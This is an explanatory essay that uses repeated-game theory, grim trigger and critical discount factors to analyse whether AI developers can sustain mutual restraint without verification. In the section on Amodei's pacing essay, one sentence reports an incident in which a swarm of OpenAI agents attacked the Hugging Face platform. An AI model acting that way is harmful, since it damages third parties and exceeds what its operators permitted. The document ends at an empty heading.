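# Sustaining restraint between AI developers by threat of punishment, without verification

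## Why restraint between AI developers is a repeated game

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable AI systems. Some of their leaders say they would prefer a slower pace if the others slowed too. No court enforces such a bargain, and the companies cannot reliably check whether their rivals are keeping it. Game theory suggests the bargain could still hold if the same developers face each other again and again. Each may hold back today because it expects a breach to start a lasting race.

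Restraint here means keeping training compute (the computing power used to build a model), capability development or deployment below what a developer would choose on its own. Racing means developing or deploying as fast as possible, whatever the others do. A breach is racing while the others expect restraint.

### What the developers have said and promised

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in work on bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). In a joint session that week with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, Hassabis added that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei said he wished he had the five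 to ten years Hassabis expected. When told he could just slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them was very hard to reach.

Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* (2026) described the two men as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would like a slowdown and neither will start one alone. That is a fair reading of the mood, but Amodei's doubt was narrower than it suggests. In the transcript that the World Economic Forum (2026) published, he was talking about China. If the United States stopped selling it chips, he went on, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out. He did not explain how. (It is also unclear who said that a slower pace "would be better for the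 world": Transformer credits Amodei, while the Forum's machine-made transcript credits Hassabis.)

A month later, Anthropic revised its own voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under earlier versions, the company had promised to reduce the risks of its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, and to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that pledge, citing a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to follow the industry-wide recommendations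 on its own. GovAI, a research institute, pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that some of those recommendations had previously been unilateral commitments.

How much changed is debatable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, so the old pledge was never quite unconditional. The new policy also has an appendix of commitments that apply where Anthropic "can be confident" that other relevant developers are doing the same, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix on competitors. A promise to restrain as long as the others do is close to a strategy for a repeated game, but it is hard to be confident that the others are restraining themselves.

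By September Amodei wanted more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and that a July incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, showed what a more capable swarm might do. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
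2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be checked.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which requires a developer to be watched but not to slow down. Development slows only in the second and third steps, which need other parties. Amodei also said that pacing does not mean halting training. Employees of several AI companies had been similarly careful in a public letter in July. According to Fortune (2026), they asked Washington to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing development, but did not yet ask any company to slow down.

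Developers could in principle write the second step into a contract. But the law firm Holland & Knight warns that American courts might treat an agreement between rivals to slow capability development as a restriction of output, and that a bare agreement to restrict output is illegal however good its motive. A developer could hardly ask a court to enforce such a contract. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei turned to legislation, and his five principles include pacing and a speed limit on AI systems building AI systems. But laws take time, and in the September essay he urged companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Until a law is in force, restraint between developers will last only if each of them finds it worth keeping.

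### One round of the game

A small model shows why that is difficult. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to restrain or race for one period, such as a quarter of a year. The payoffs below represent everything a developer cares about, including profit, industry position and its own exposure to a disaster. They are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

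| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 1, 16 |
| **A races** | 16, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B restrains, A gets 10 by restraining and 16 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 4 by racing. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 4, when each could have had 10 if both had restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The payoff of 1 corresponds to the careful developer falling behind while the race goes on without it, which is the outcome Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the unilateral pledge.

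Taking turns at racing would not help them either. When one races and the other restrains, they get 17 in total, an average of 8.5 each, which is less than 10.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and induces others to do so. He may be right, but in this game even a developer that sincerely prefers mutual restraint races, so an outsider can infer very little about a developer's sincerity from its racing.

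Not everyone agrees that this table describes AI races. If racing alone brings a risk of disaster that outweighs the extra profit, the lone racer might get 8 instead of 16. Then the best reply to restraint is restraint (10 against 8), while the best reply to racing is still racing (4 against 1). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Neither developer is tempted to cheat a partner it trusts, so the difficulty is establishing trust. With these numbers, A should restrain itself if it thinks B is at least 60 percent likely to do the same, and race otherwise. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no degree of trust makes restraint the better choice.

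*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) derives both situations from one model, in which two firms' progress raises the chance of a disaster that ends all profits. While the risk is small relative to the profit from further progress, each firm prefers to keep developing whatever its rival does. Once the risk is large enough, each prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. On this account, developers might start in something like the first table and move towards the second as their systems become more dangerous.

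The Davos answers cannot show which game the developers are in. Chang asked Hassabis to compare a world where everyone pauses with one where nobody does, and a developer would choose the pause in either game. The answer that would distinguish the games is whether a developer would carry on if all its rivals had already paused and would not find out. In the published exchanges, nobody asked either man that question.

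In a third possible game, the payoffs are those of the original table, except that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each developer instead of 10. Both developers then prefer racing together to restraining together, so there is no bargain to protect and the threat of a race deters neither of them. Judging by Amodei's essays, whether developers are in this game seems to depend a good deal on the date and on how much restraint is proposed. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because people could learn too little from the models of the time about how to make later ones safe. Today he favours slowing down, yet he still calls a stop or a pause both infeasible and undesirable. The same developer can be in the third game when the proposal is a halt and in the prisoner's dilemma when the proposal is a slower pace.

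The prisoner's dilemma is the hard case among games in which a bargain is worth having. Mutual restraint sustains itself in an assurance game once both sides expect it, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side still gains by defecting. Restraint then needs another incentive, which repeated play might provide.

### What repetition adds

Developers choose their pace repeatedly, with each training run and each release, and they revise their public commitments as they go. Anthropic's changelog, for example, lists five versions of its policy between September 2023 and February 2026. The simplest way to describe this is as a repeated game. In every period, the developers play the game in the table above, called the stage game, and they know something about what happened earlier before they make each choice.

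Since payoffs now arrive over time, the model needs a rate of exchange between present and future. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a developer puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period counts as 9 today, and one of 10 the period after counts as 8.1. Mutual restraint that lasts forever is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ),

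which comes to 100 at δ = 0.9. Mutual racing forever is worth 4 / (1 − δ), or 40. The difference of 60 is what the developers stand to lose, and it is far larger than the 6 that a lone racer gains in a single period.

A strategy in such a game specifies what the developer will do after every possible history of what it has observed. One strategy is to always race. Another is grim trigger, under which a developer shows restraint until it sees a breach and then races forever.

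A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a single round, the only Nash equilibrium is for both developers to race. Repetition makes restraint possible between patient developers but does not guarantee it, because both developers always racing is still a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that is not credible. Suppose A threatens to ruin both companies if B ever races. If B restrains, A never has to act and neither gains by changing its strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Yet if B did race, A would be foolish to carry out the threat, and B may well know that. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories the strategies would never produce. Grim trigger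 can pass this test. After a breach, each developer expects the other to race from then on, so it does better to race and get 4 than to restrain and get 1. Grim trigger deters the initial breach only if δ reaches a critical value.

The punishment also depends on a developer being able to speed up again after slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops can never restart, so it cannot respond to a rival's racing by racing itself. Slowing training is presumably easier to reverse than dissolving a research team.

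### What "unverifiable" can mean

A player using grim trigger keeps its restraint until it sees a breach, so the strategy depends on what players can observe. Verification is an arrangement that gives the parties reliable evidence of whether each has kept its restraint. Monitoring is a broader term for whatever players learn about each other's past actions, by any route. A bargain without verification may still have plenty of monitoring, and people who call restraint in AI unverifiable can mean quite different things.

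"Without verification" may mean that there is no evidence at all. A rival could then train a larger model in its own data centre without anyone outside noticing a difference. No strategy can respond to a breach that nobody notices, so the rival collects its extra 6 in every period, and the repeated game has the same outcome as the single round. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because a lone restrainer's payoff drops from 10 to 1, and a developer that could observe its own payoff each period would learn of the breach from that alone. For there to be no evidence, the losses must appear too late, or be too entangled with other causes, for anyone to trace them to the breach.

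Evidence that a developer has broken the bargain may be noisy. If a competitor releases a surprisingly good model, it may have broken the bargain, or its researchers may have found a more efficient method while keeping to it. A developer that punishes every such surprise will eventually start a race when no one has broken the bargain, but if it never punishes them, its rivals have no reason to hold back.

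The evidence may also be sound but late. Rivals might learn what a developer was doing for the past three quarters only after it releases a model. During that time the breaching developer received 16 a quarter instead of 10, for a total gain of 18 before discounting, and it may also have built up a lead.

Which of these applies depends on what the developers have agreed to restrain. Training compute is largely hidden. Holland & Knight lists the amount of compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems as things a pacing agreement could cover. All three are internal to the company, which is why Amodei ties the verifiability of any pacing commitment to his embedded evaluators. Deployment is easier to observe, because competitors can test a product on the day it is released to customers.

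Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, leaned towards that second kind of restraint when he endorsed Amodei's call. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A bargain over releases would be much easier to police, but it would leave a good part of the race untouched. A model can help to build its successor without ever being released, and Anthropic's own policy provides for risk reports on models it uses only internally, including any it uses for large-scale autonomous research. If a competitor releases nothing for six months, the others can see that, but they can't tell from it whether the competitor has slowed down.

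## How the threat of a lasting race sustains restraint when breaches are seen

Suppose for now that each developer learns at the end of every quarter exactly what the others did, which game theorists call perfect monitoring. Real AI developers know much less about each other, but if the threat of a race fails even under perfect monitoring, it is unlikely to work when the evidence is poor.

### The critical discount factor

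Suppose A and B both play grim trigger and neither has breached yet. If A restrains this quarter, B will restrain next quarter. If A races, B will race in every later quarter, and A can then do no better than to keep racing. Let R be the payoff from joint restraint, T (for temptation) the lone racer's payoff, and P (for punishment) the payoff from joint racing. Restraining throughout is worth R / (1 − δ) to A.

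A breach gives A the temptation payoff once and the punishment payoff ever after:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Restraint pays at least as well as a breach when

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. With the payoffs in the running example (R = 10, T = 16, P = 4), it is 6/12, or 0.5.

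The same condition is easier to see by comparing A's gain from a breach with its later losses. A gains an extra 6 now but loses 6 in every later quarter, and those losses are worth 6δ/(1 − δ) today. At δ = 0.5 they are worth 6, so A is indifferent. At δ = 0.9 they are worth 54, so a breach leaves A 48 worse off. At δ = 0.4 they are worth 4, so A gains 2 by breaching.

One half has no special standing. It also comes out of the examples in two teaching texts, LSE's *Repeated Games* and an online textbook chapter with the same title, *Repeated Games*, probably because small round payoffs tend to produce it. Other payoffs give quite different thresholds:

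| | R | T | P | Critical δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10 | 16 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Racing alone pays less | 10 | 13 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Racing alone pays more | 10 | 18 | 4 | 0.57 |
| A lasting race is worse | 10 | 16 | 2 | 0.43 |
| A lasting race is milder | 10 | 16 | 7 | 0.67 |
| A lasting race is barely worse than restraint | 10 | 16 | 9 | 0.86 |

(The table stops at T = 18 because above 19 the pair would earn more by taking turns at racing alone than by restraining together.)

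A developer that finds the race tolerable is therefore hard to deter, even if the temptation is modest. So safety work that makes racing less dangerous can make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a new technique adds 2 to both T and P, while R stays at 10. The critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the technique also adds 2 to R, the factor stays at 0.5.

### Why checking a single breach is enough

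The derivation compared restraint with one alternative, breaching now and racing forever. A has endless other plans, such as racing for two quarters, holding back for one and then racing again, but the one-shot deviation principle makes it unnecessary to check them all. Under this principle, if no player can gain by departing from its strategy in a single period and then returning to it, whatever has happened before, then no player can gain by any series of departures.

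LSE's notes prove the principle first for plans that depart from the strategy a finite number of times. If such a plan does better overall than the strategy, the proof starts with its last departure. If undoing that departure would destroy the plan's gain, the departure is profitable by itself. If some gain would remain, the departure is dropped and the same test is applied to the one before. Continuing backwards eventually reaches a single profitable departure. Plans with infinitely many departures can be reduced to the finite case because future payoffs are discounted. Payoffs far enough in the future count for so little that the plan can be cut off at some distant date and still keep at least half of its gain, which leaves a finite number of departures.

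For grim trigger, this leaves two situations to check. If nobody has breached, the condition on δ ensures that a developer does no better by racing. After a breach, restraining for one quarter would lower a developer's payoff by 3 without changing what happens later. The strategy must have a developer race after its own breach as well as after its rival's. Otherwise A, having breached, would be supposed to return to restraint while B races, and A would not do that.

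### The theorems of Friedman and of Fudenberg and Maskin

The economist James Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, extended the argument well beyond the prisoner's dilemma, with oligopolies in mind. For any feasible payoffs that give every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those payoffs if the players are patient enough. In the proof, the players take the actions that produce those payoffs until somebody departs from them, and then play the stage-game equilibrium forever. A breach brings a limited gain once and a loss in every later period, so for δ close enough to 1 the losses outweigh the gain. Friedman claimed only a Nash equilibrium, but his strategies are also subgame-perfect, because no player can gain by departing from a repeated stage-game equilibrium.

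In the introduction to *A non-cooperative equilibrium for supergames* (reprinted 1989), Friedman argued that the usual notion of a threat makes no sense in such games, and he used "temptation" instead. "Threat" overstates what grim trigger requires, since no developer has to act against its own interest after a breach.

Friedman's punishment can be no harsher than an equilibrium of the stage game. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, allowed harsher punishments. They proved that two sufficiently patient players can sustain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to when it plays its best response.

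This adds nothing in the running example. The worst B can do to A is race, and A's best reply is to race too. A then gets 4, so its minmax payoff equals its payoff in the race. Permanent racing is therefore already the harshest punishment available. When δ is below 0.5, no strategy can keep both developers restraining in every quarter.

The theorem matters when developers can punish in other ways, such as selling below cost to ruin a rival. Such a punishment might hold the rival's payoff well below 4, but it would also hurt the developer carrying it out, so that developer needs a reason to go through with it. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players, both minmax each other for a fixed number of periods after a breach and then return to the bargain. If either departs from the punishment, it starts over. The punishment must last long enough to wipe out the gain from a breach, but be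 short enough that each player prefers to complete it and return to the bargain.

With three or more players this can fail, because there may be no set of actions that minmaxes everyone at once. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players each choose between two actions, and all three get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are. Because all three always receive the same payoff, punishing one player hurts the punishers equally, and rewarding the punishers also rewards the culprit.

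Fudenberg and Maskin therefore required that, with three or more players, the set of payoffs above the minmax have as many dimensions as there are players. This makes it possible to raise one player's payoff without raising the others' by the same amount. Players who punish a breach then receive a small bonus in every later period, which they lose if they shirk the punishment. AI developers probably meet the condition, since each cares a great deal about which one gets ahead. Developers that cared only about a shared catastrophe would come close to violating it, but they would also have little reason to race.

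### Restraint is one equilibrium among many

These theorems show that restraint is possible but give no reason to expect it. Both developers racing in every quarter remains an equilibrium at any δ, and Friedman and Oprea (2012) point out in *A Continuous Dilemma* that the folk theorem supports this outcome just as easily as cooperation.

The threat of a lasting race can also support lopsided bargains. Suppose A races every second quarter while B never races, and any other racing starts a permanent race. A then averages 13 a quarter and B averages 5.5. B still does better than the 4 it would get in a race, and with the payoffs from the running example, the arrangement is an equilibrium once δ reaches about 0.85. So two developers that both favour restraint could easily disagree about which version they are supposed to keep.

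Developers too impatient for joint restraint may still be able to agree to take turns racing alone. This averages 8.5 a quarter instead of 10 but is easier to enforce. The developer whose turn it is to hold back gets 1 now and 16 next quarter, against 4 in each if it breaks the arrangement. It keeps to the arrangement when 1 + 16δ ≥ 4 + 4δ, or δ is at least 0.25.

A patient developer can have good reason to try restraint even if it thinks its rival will probably race. Suppose A thinks that B either plays grim trigger, with probability p, or races whatever happens. At δ = 0.9, if both play grim trigger, A gains 48 compared with racing from the start. If B always races, A gets 1 instead of 4 for one quarter and then joins the race, so it loses 3. Restraint is therefore worth trying when 48p ≥ 3(1 − p), which requires p to be at least about 6 percent. At δ = 0.6 the possible gain falls to 3,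 and p must be at least 50 percent. The lone restrainer's payoff affects this decision, although it does not appear in the formula for the critical discount factor. If it were much lower than 1, even patient developers might hesitate to restrain first.

So even above the critical discount factor, restraint lasts only if each developer expects the others to show restraint and they roughly agree on what counts as a breach. Public statements such as Amodei's could help with both, even though no court enforces them.

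### A known last round

Suppose A and B agree to restrain until the end of 2028, and both expect to race from January 2029 whatever happens before then. In the last quarter of 2028, a breach brings 6 and leads to no later loss, because both will race anyway. Both therefore race in that quarter. A breach in the quarter before then leads to no later loss either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, back to the start of the agreement. According to Friedman and Oprea, John Nash was apparently the first to point this out, in private correspondence quoted in a 1952 paper. He also noted that patient players in an infinite series of rounds can cooperate using grim trigger.

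Cooperation unravels because the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium to play in the last round. If the stage game has two equilibria, players can finish on the better one as a reward for cooperating or on the worse one as a punishment for cheating. LSE's notes give a two-round example in which players cooperate for 5 each in the first round, although either could get 6 by cheating. If both cooperated, they play an equilibrium worth 4 each in the second round, and otherwise one worth 1 each. The threat deters cheating whenever δ is at least 1/3. Similarly, a known end does not make restraint unravel in an AI race that is really an assurance game, because joint restraint is already an equilibrium of a single round.

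At least in laboratories, people do not reason all the way back from the last round. Friedman and Oprea review experiments in which subjects played a series of ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against changing opponents. Most subjects cooperated in the early rounds, even after practice. Cooperation began to decline around the fifth round and was rare after the eighth.

One explanation, taken from a 1986 analysis by Radner, is that a developer loses very little by waiting. A developer can play grim trigger until the last round and race only then. Without discounting, and with the running payoffs, its total payoff is at most 9 below that of the best possible reply to a rival using the same kind of strategy, however early the rival breaches. Over 40 quarters, that is less than 0.25 a quarter. But a developer that breaches far too early loses 6 for almost every remaining quarter.

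Doubt about the rival can have the same effect. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in a long game with a fixed end, a small chance that a player is committed to grim trigger can keep even purely self-interested players cooperating for most of it. With the running payoffs and no discounting, the reasoning of their proof implies that a 10 percent chance is enough while at least 25 quarters remain. But the result depends on which commitment the players suspect. By varying that commitment, Fudenberg and Maskin could produce any outcome possible in the infinite game, so the doubt prevents the unravelling but still leaves many equilibria.

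An agreement between developers is probably better off without a fixed expiry date. A likely end weakens restraint much less if nobody knows when it will come, because in each quarter a developer that breaches could still lose the benefits of continued restraint.

### More than two developers

With several developers, the bargain holds only if every developer meets the condition. Each developer's threshold depends on its own payoffs, so δ must reach the highest threshold. A third developer, C, that has fallen behind might get only 7 from joint restraint, because restraint would freeze its disadvantage, while its T and P are still 16 and 4. Its critical discount factor is then 9/12, or 0.75. If δ is 0.7 for all three, A and B would keep the bargain but C would break it.

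Under grim trigger, C's breach ends restraint for everyone. A's and B's payoffs drop from 10 to 4 even though neither did anything wrong, and if they expect this, they have little reason to start restraining. They could agree to tolerate C's breach and keep restraint between the two of them, but this makes sense only if restraint is still worthwhile while another developer races. Anthropic denied that it is when it dropped its unilateral pledge to pause.

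Restraint is also harder to sustain among more developers. If each of five developers has a 95 percent chance of meeting its own condition, and the chances are independent, there is a 77 percent chance that all five do. For ten developers, the chance is 60 percent. Real developers share many of the same investors and customers, so their conditions are unlikely to be independent, but a large group still has more ways to fail than a pair.

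Developers also have to learn of breaches by rivals they cannot observe. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studied players who see only what their neighbours in a network do and can send messages only to those neighbours. In this setting, the folk theorem holds in general if and only if the network stays connected when any one player is removed. For example, if developer B is the only link between developers A and C, C depends on B to report whether A has breached, and B may have reasons to lie. When reports can travel by two separate routes, no single developer can suppress or invent them.

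### What the result assumes

The condition δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) is only as good as the assumptions behind it, and there are five:

- Play continues indefinitely. There is no known last round, and no breach gives a developer a lead so large that its rivals can no longer punish it.
- The payoffs stay the same. A breakthrough that makes racing unusually profitable for one quarter can break a bargain that held until then. At δ = 0.9 the prospect of a lasting race still deters a developer offered anything up to 64 for a single quarter's racing, but at δ = 0.6 only up to 19.
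- The developers are similarly patient. If one of them has a δ below its threshold, the patience of the others does not help.
- Every developer sees a breach by the end of the quarter in which it happens, and nobody mistakes restraint for a breach.
- The punishment is credible. Subgame perfection guarantees this only in a narrow sense. The race also costs the developers that were betrayed 6 a quarter, and they could agree with the culprit to call it off. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, warn that players who can renegotiate after a breach may never carry out a punishment that hurts them too.

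## How patient a developer is, and what happens if the race can be won

Companies do not report a discount factor, so an outsider has to build one from its parts:

- The length of a period, which here is the time rivals need to see a breach and respond to it.
- The cost of capital, meaning the annual return a company must offer its investors.
- The chance that the developer or its rival fails, sells itself or drops out of the frontier.
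- The chance that the game ends for outside reasons, for example because a law takes the choice of pace away from companies.

The last two have the same effect as impatience, though they are not impatience in the ordinary sense. If next year's round has a 10 percent chance of never taking place, its payoff is worth 10 percent less today. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, notes that a random ending is equivalent to discounting when players do not know the date in advance. What happens after the ending does not affect restraint, provided a developer would get the same whether or not it had kept the bargain.

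Let r be the annual cost of capital, f each developer's annual chance of failing or being replaced, and e the annual chance of an outside ending. If these are independent, a payoff one year ahead has the weight

(1 − f)²(1 − e) / (1 + r).

The failure term is squared because the bargain lasts only if both developers survive. With illustrative values of 15 percent for r and 10 percent each for f and e, the annual discount factor is 0.729/1.15, or about 0.63. The quarterly factor is the fourth root of that, 0.89, and the monthly factor is the twelfth root, 0.96. So the δ of 0.9 in the running example corresponds to a company with fairly expensive capital and a fairly uncertain future.

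A shorter period raises δ but leaves the critical discount factor at 0.5, because R, T and P all shrink in the same proportion. Ordinary commercial impatience is therefore less of a threat to restraint than it first appears. For the quarterly δ to fall to 0.5, a developer would have to value a payoff one year away at only about 6 percent of the same payoff today (0.5⁴). If rivals needed a whole year to respond, an annual δ of 0.63 would still be enough for A and B, but not for a laggard like C, whose threshold was 0.75.

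### Funding, listings and short leads

A developer's patience can also change from one quarter to the next. A developer that needs to raise money soon or is about to list its shares may value a strong model far more before the deal than after it. A company that will run out of cash without new funding may hardly care about a race two years away.

Cooperation can survive occasional impatience. Salmi describes a result by Baye and Jansen (1996) for games in which the discount factor varies and players see its current value before they act. Players cooperate when it is high and play the one-round equilibrium when it is low, without treating that as a breach. This works well only if very low values are extremely rare. AI developers would have to excuse a rival that races before a share sale, which would give each developer a reason to claim it was short of money.

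A planned exit is more dangerous, because it resembles a known last round. In Salmi's model, the danger depends on who knows the date. Each of two players knows when it will leave but not when the other will, and the game ends at the first departure. If the dates are independent, cooperation can last until one player's final period. A player with two periods left still cooperates, because the other probably expects to stay longer and will cooperate once more, and the departing player can exploit that cooperation in its last period.

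If the dates are strongly correlated, this simple strategy fails, because each player suspects that the other is about to leave too. But for any correlation short of perfect, Salmi constructs an equilibrium in which players cooperate for most of a long game, with some randomising near the end. Cooperation unravels completely only when both players know the date and each knows that the other knows it. A developer's secret plan to sell itself in 2028 would therefore damage restraint less than a public announcement of the sale.

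Short leads at the frontier might also seem to shorten developers' planning horizons. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how long each leading model stayed at the top of its capability index, which combines over 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. None of the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed on top for 100 days, and the median was about seven weeks.

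But these figures are for models, and a developer's new model can overtake its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 overtook it and led for another 98, so the company was in front for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the index as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. More importantly, rivals can still punish a developer that has lost first place, and it can still benefit from their restraint. Being overtaken lowers δ only if it makes a company much more likely to fail or give up. The shortness of these leads matters more to whether a breach could win the race outright.

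### When a breach can win the race

Grim trigger works because the developer that breaches has to live with the race it started. Suppose instead that racing alone for one quarter gives that developer, with probability w, a decisive lead, meaning a capability advantage after which rivals can no longer punish it. This lead is worth W per period forever. With probability 1 − w, the developer gains no decisive lead and the usual race follows.

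A breach then pays T now and, from the next quarter on, an average of wW + (1 − w)P per quarter. Restraint requires

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[wW + (1 − w)P].

Solving for w gives the highest chance of winning that restraint can survive:

w ≤ [R − (1 − δ)T − δP] / [δ(W − P)].

With the running payoffs, δ = 0.9 and W = 100, winning is worth ten times as much as joint restraint. The numerator is 4.8 and the denominator 86.4, so the threat deters a breach only if w is below about 5.6 percent. As δ approaches 1, this limit rises only to (R − P)/(W − P), or 6.25 percent, because a more patient developer gives more weight to everything that follows a breach, including the prize. If the average payoff after a breach exceeds 10, the payoff from joint restraint, the threat cannot deter even the most patient developer.

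| Chance that a quarter's lone racing wins (w) | Critical δ when W = 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.54 |
| 3% | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.83 |
| 6% | 0.96 |
| 7% | none |

The result depends heavily on W. At δ = 0.9, restraint holds if the chance of winning the race is at most 33 percent when W is 20, but only about half a percent when W is 1,000.

Judging by past leads, a single quarter's head start looks unlikely to settle the race, so w is probably small. GPT-4's lead of almost a year was not decisive, and no lead since has been either. A developer that broke a bargain would also have to stay ahead of developers outside it. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

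But the record covers only released models, from a period when every developer was racing. A developer racing while its rivals hold back would pull further ahead than OpenAI did with GPT-4, and might keep its best model internal. If AI systems are now speeding up the building of their successors, as Amodei argues, a lead of a few months could also compound, as it did not in 2023. Values of 1 percent and 10 percent for w both seem defensible, and the limit lies between them.

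The condition also assumes that nobody ever wins the joint race. Suppose instead that each developer has a 1 percent chance per quarter of winning, after which the winner gets 100 per quarter and the loser gets 0. At δ = 0.9 the race is then worth about 110 to each developer, more than the 100 from lasting restraint, so both would rather race. If the loser gets −100 per quarter instead, the race is worth only about 34, less than the original 40, and the threat of a race becomes stronger. The effect of a winnable race on restraint therefore depends on how much developers fear losing as well as on how much they want to win.

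### When patience favours a fight

Economists have found the same problem in markets where firms can destroy each other. Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, added permanent bankruptcy to the standard model of repeated competition. Each firm's financial strength fluctuates, all firms can observe it, and a stronger firm is more likely to survive a price war. Under certain conditions, including that no new firms can enter, sufficiently patient firms cannot collude. In every Nash equilibrium, a price war starts almost at once and continues until at most one firm is left.

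Any firm can start such a war, so it will keep the peace only if it expects to earn at least its chance of winning multiplied by the monopoly profit. If the peace held, each firm would eventually be the strong one, and patient firms could wait until then to attack. When a strong firm's chance of winning times the monopoly profit exceeds an equal share of the profits from collusion, the firms' demands add up to more than there is to divide. The weak firm would willingly promise the strong one a larger share, but the strong firm attacks while it can because it knows the weak firm would no longer want to pay once it became strong itself.

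The outcome depends on how much a monopolist earns compared with the group. If two colluding firms together earn exactly the monopoly profit, war follows when a strong firm's chance of winning is above one half. If they earn 50 percent more than a monopolist, its chance must exceed three quarters. If they earn twice as much, because each serves customers the other could not serve as well, collusion can last however likely the strong firm is to win. In the running example, joint restraint is worth 20 in total and the prize for winning is 100, so a developer would want to fight if its chance of winning were above 10 percent, even if losing left it with nothing.

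Wiseman's cases include the steamboat price war of 1824 to 1826 between New York and New Jersey, in which Cornelius Vanderbilt's line at one point charged nothing and its poorer competitor collapsed. In the railroad cartel of the 1880s, a price war could not remove a rival from the market, because courts relieved bankrupt railroads of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices. The cartel could therefore keep using price wars as punishment. AI developers are more like the railroads if a company that falls far behind can still get funding and return.

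In Wiseman's model, impatience can help collusion because an impatient firm cares more about its losses during the war and less about the monopoly afterwards. Impatience can also make the decisive-lead condition easier to meet when racing lowers a developer's payoff at first. Suppose a crash programme leaves the lone racer with 2 in the quarter of the breach instead of 16, but has a 10 percent chance of winning 100 per quarter. Restraint then holds only if δ is below about 0.69, because a more patient developer would accept the initial loss for the chance of winning.

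McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, argue that winning a war or lawsuit today improves the winner's position for years and saves it the cost of guarding against the loser, and that an eliminated loser cannot retaliate. In their laboratory experiment, subjects chose between a certain payoff from settling and a gamble on conflict, with a fixed chance that the game would continue. They fought more often when that chance was higher. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found the reverse in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a chance of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, add that in their model the waste from conflict also increases with the potential growth of resources, which is a worrying result for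 an industry that expects to grow quickly.

McBride and Skaperdas point out that none of this contradicts the folk theorem. Peaceful equilibria may exist alongside the violent one at some discount factors, but a long future is no longer automatically a reason to expect restraint.

### "Why I Think Pause is Impossible"

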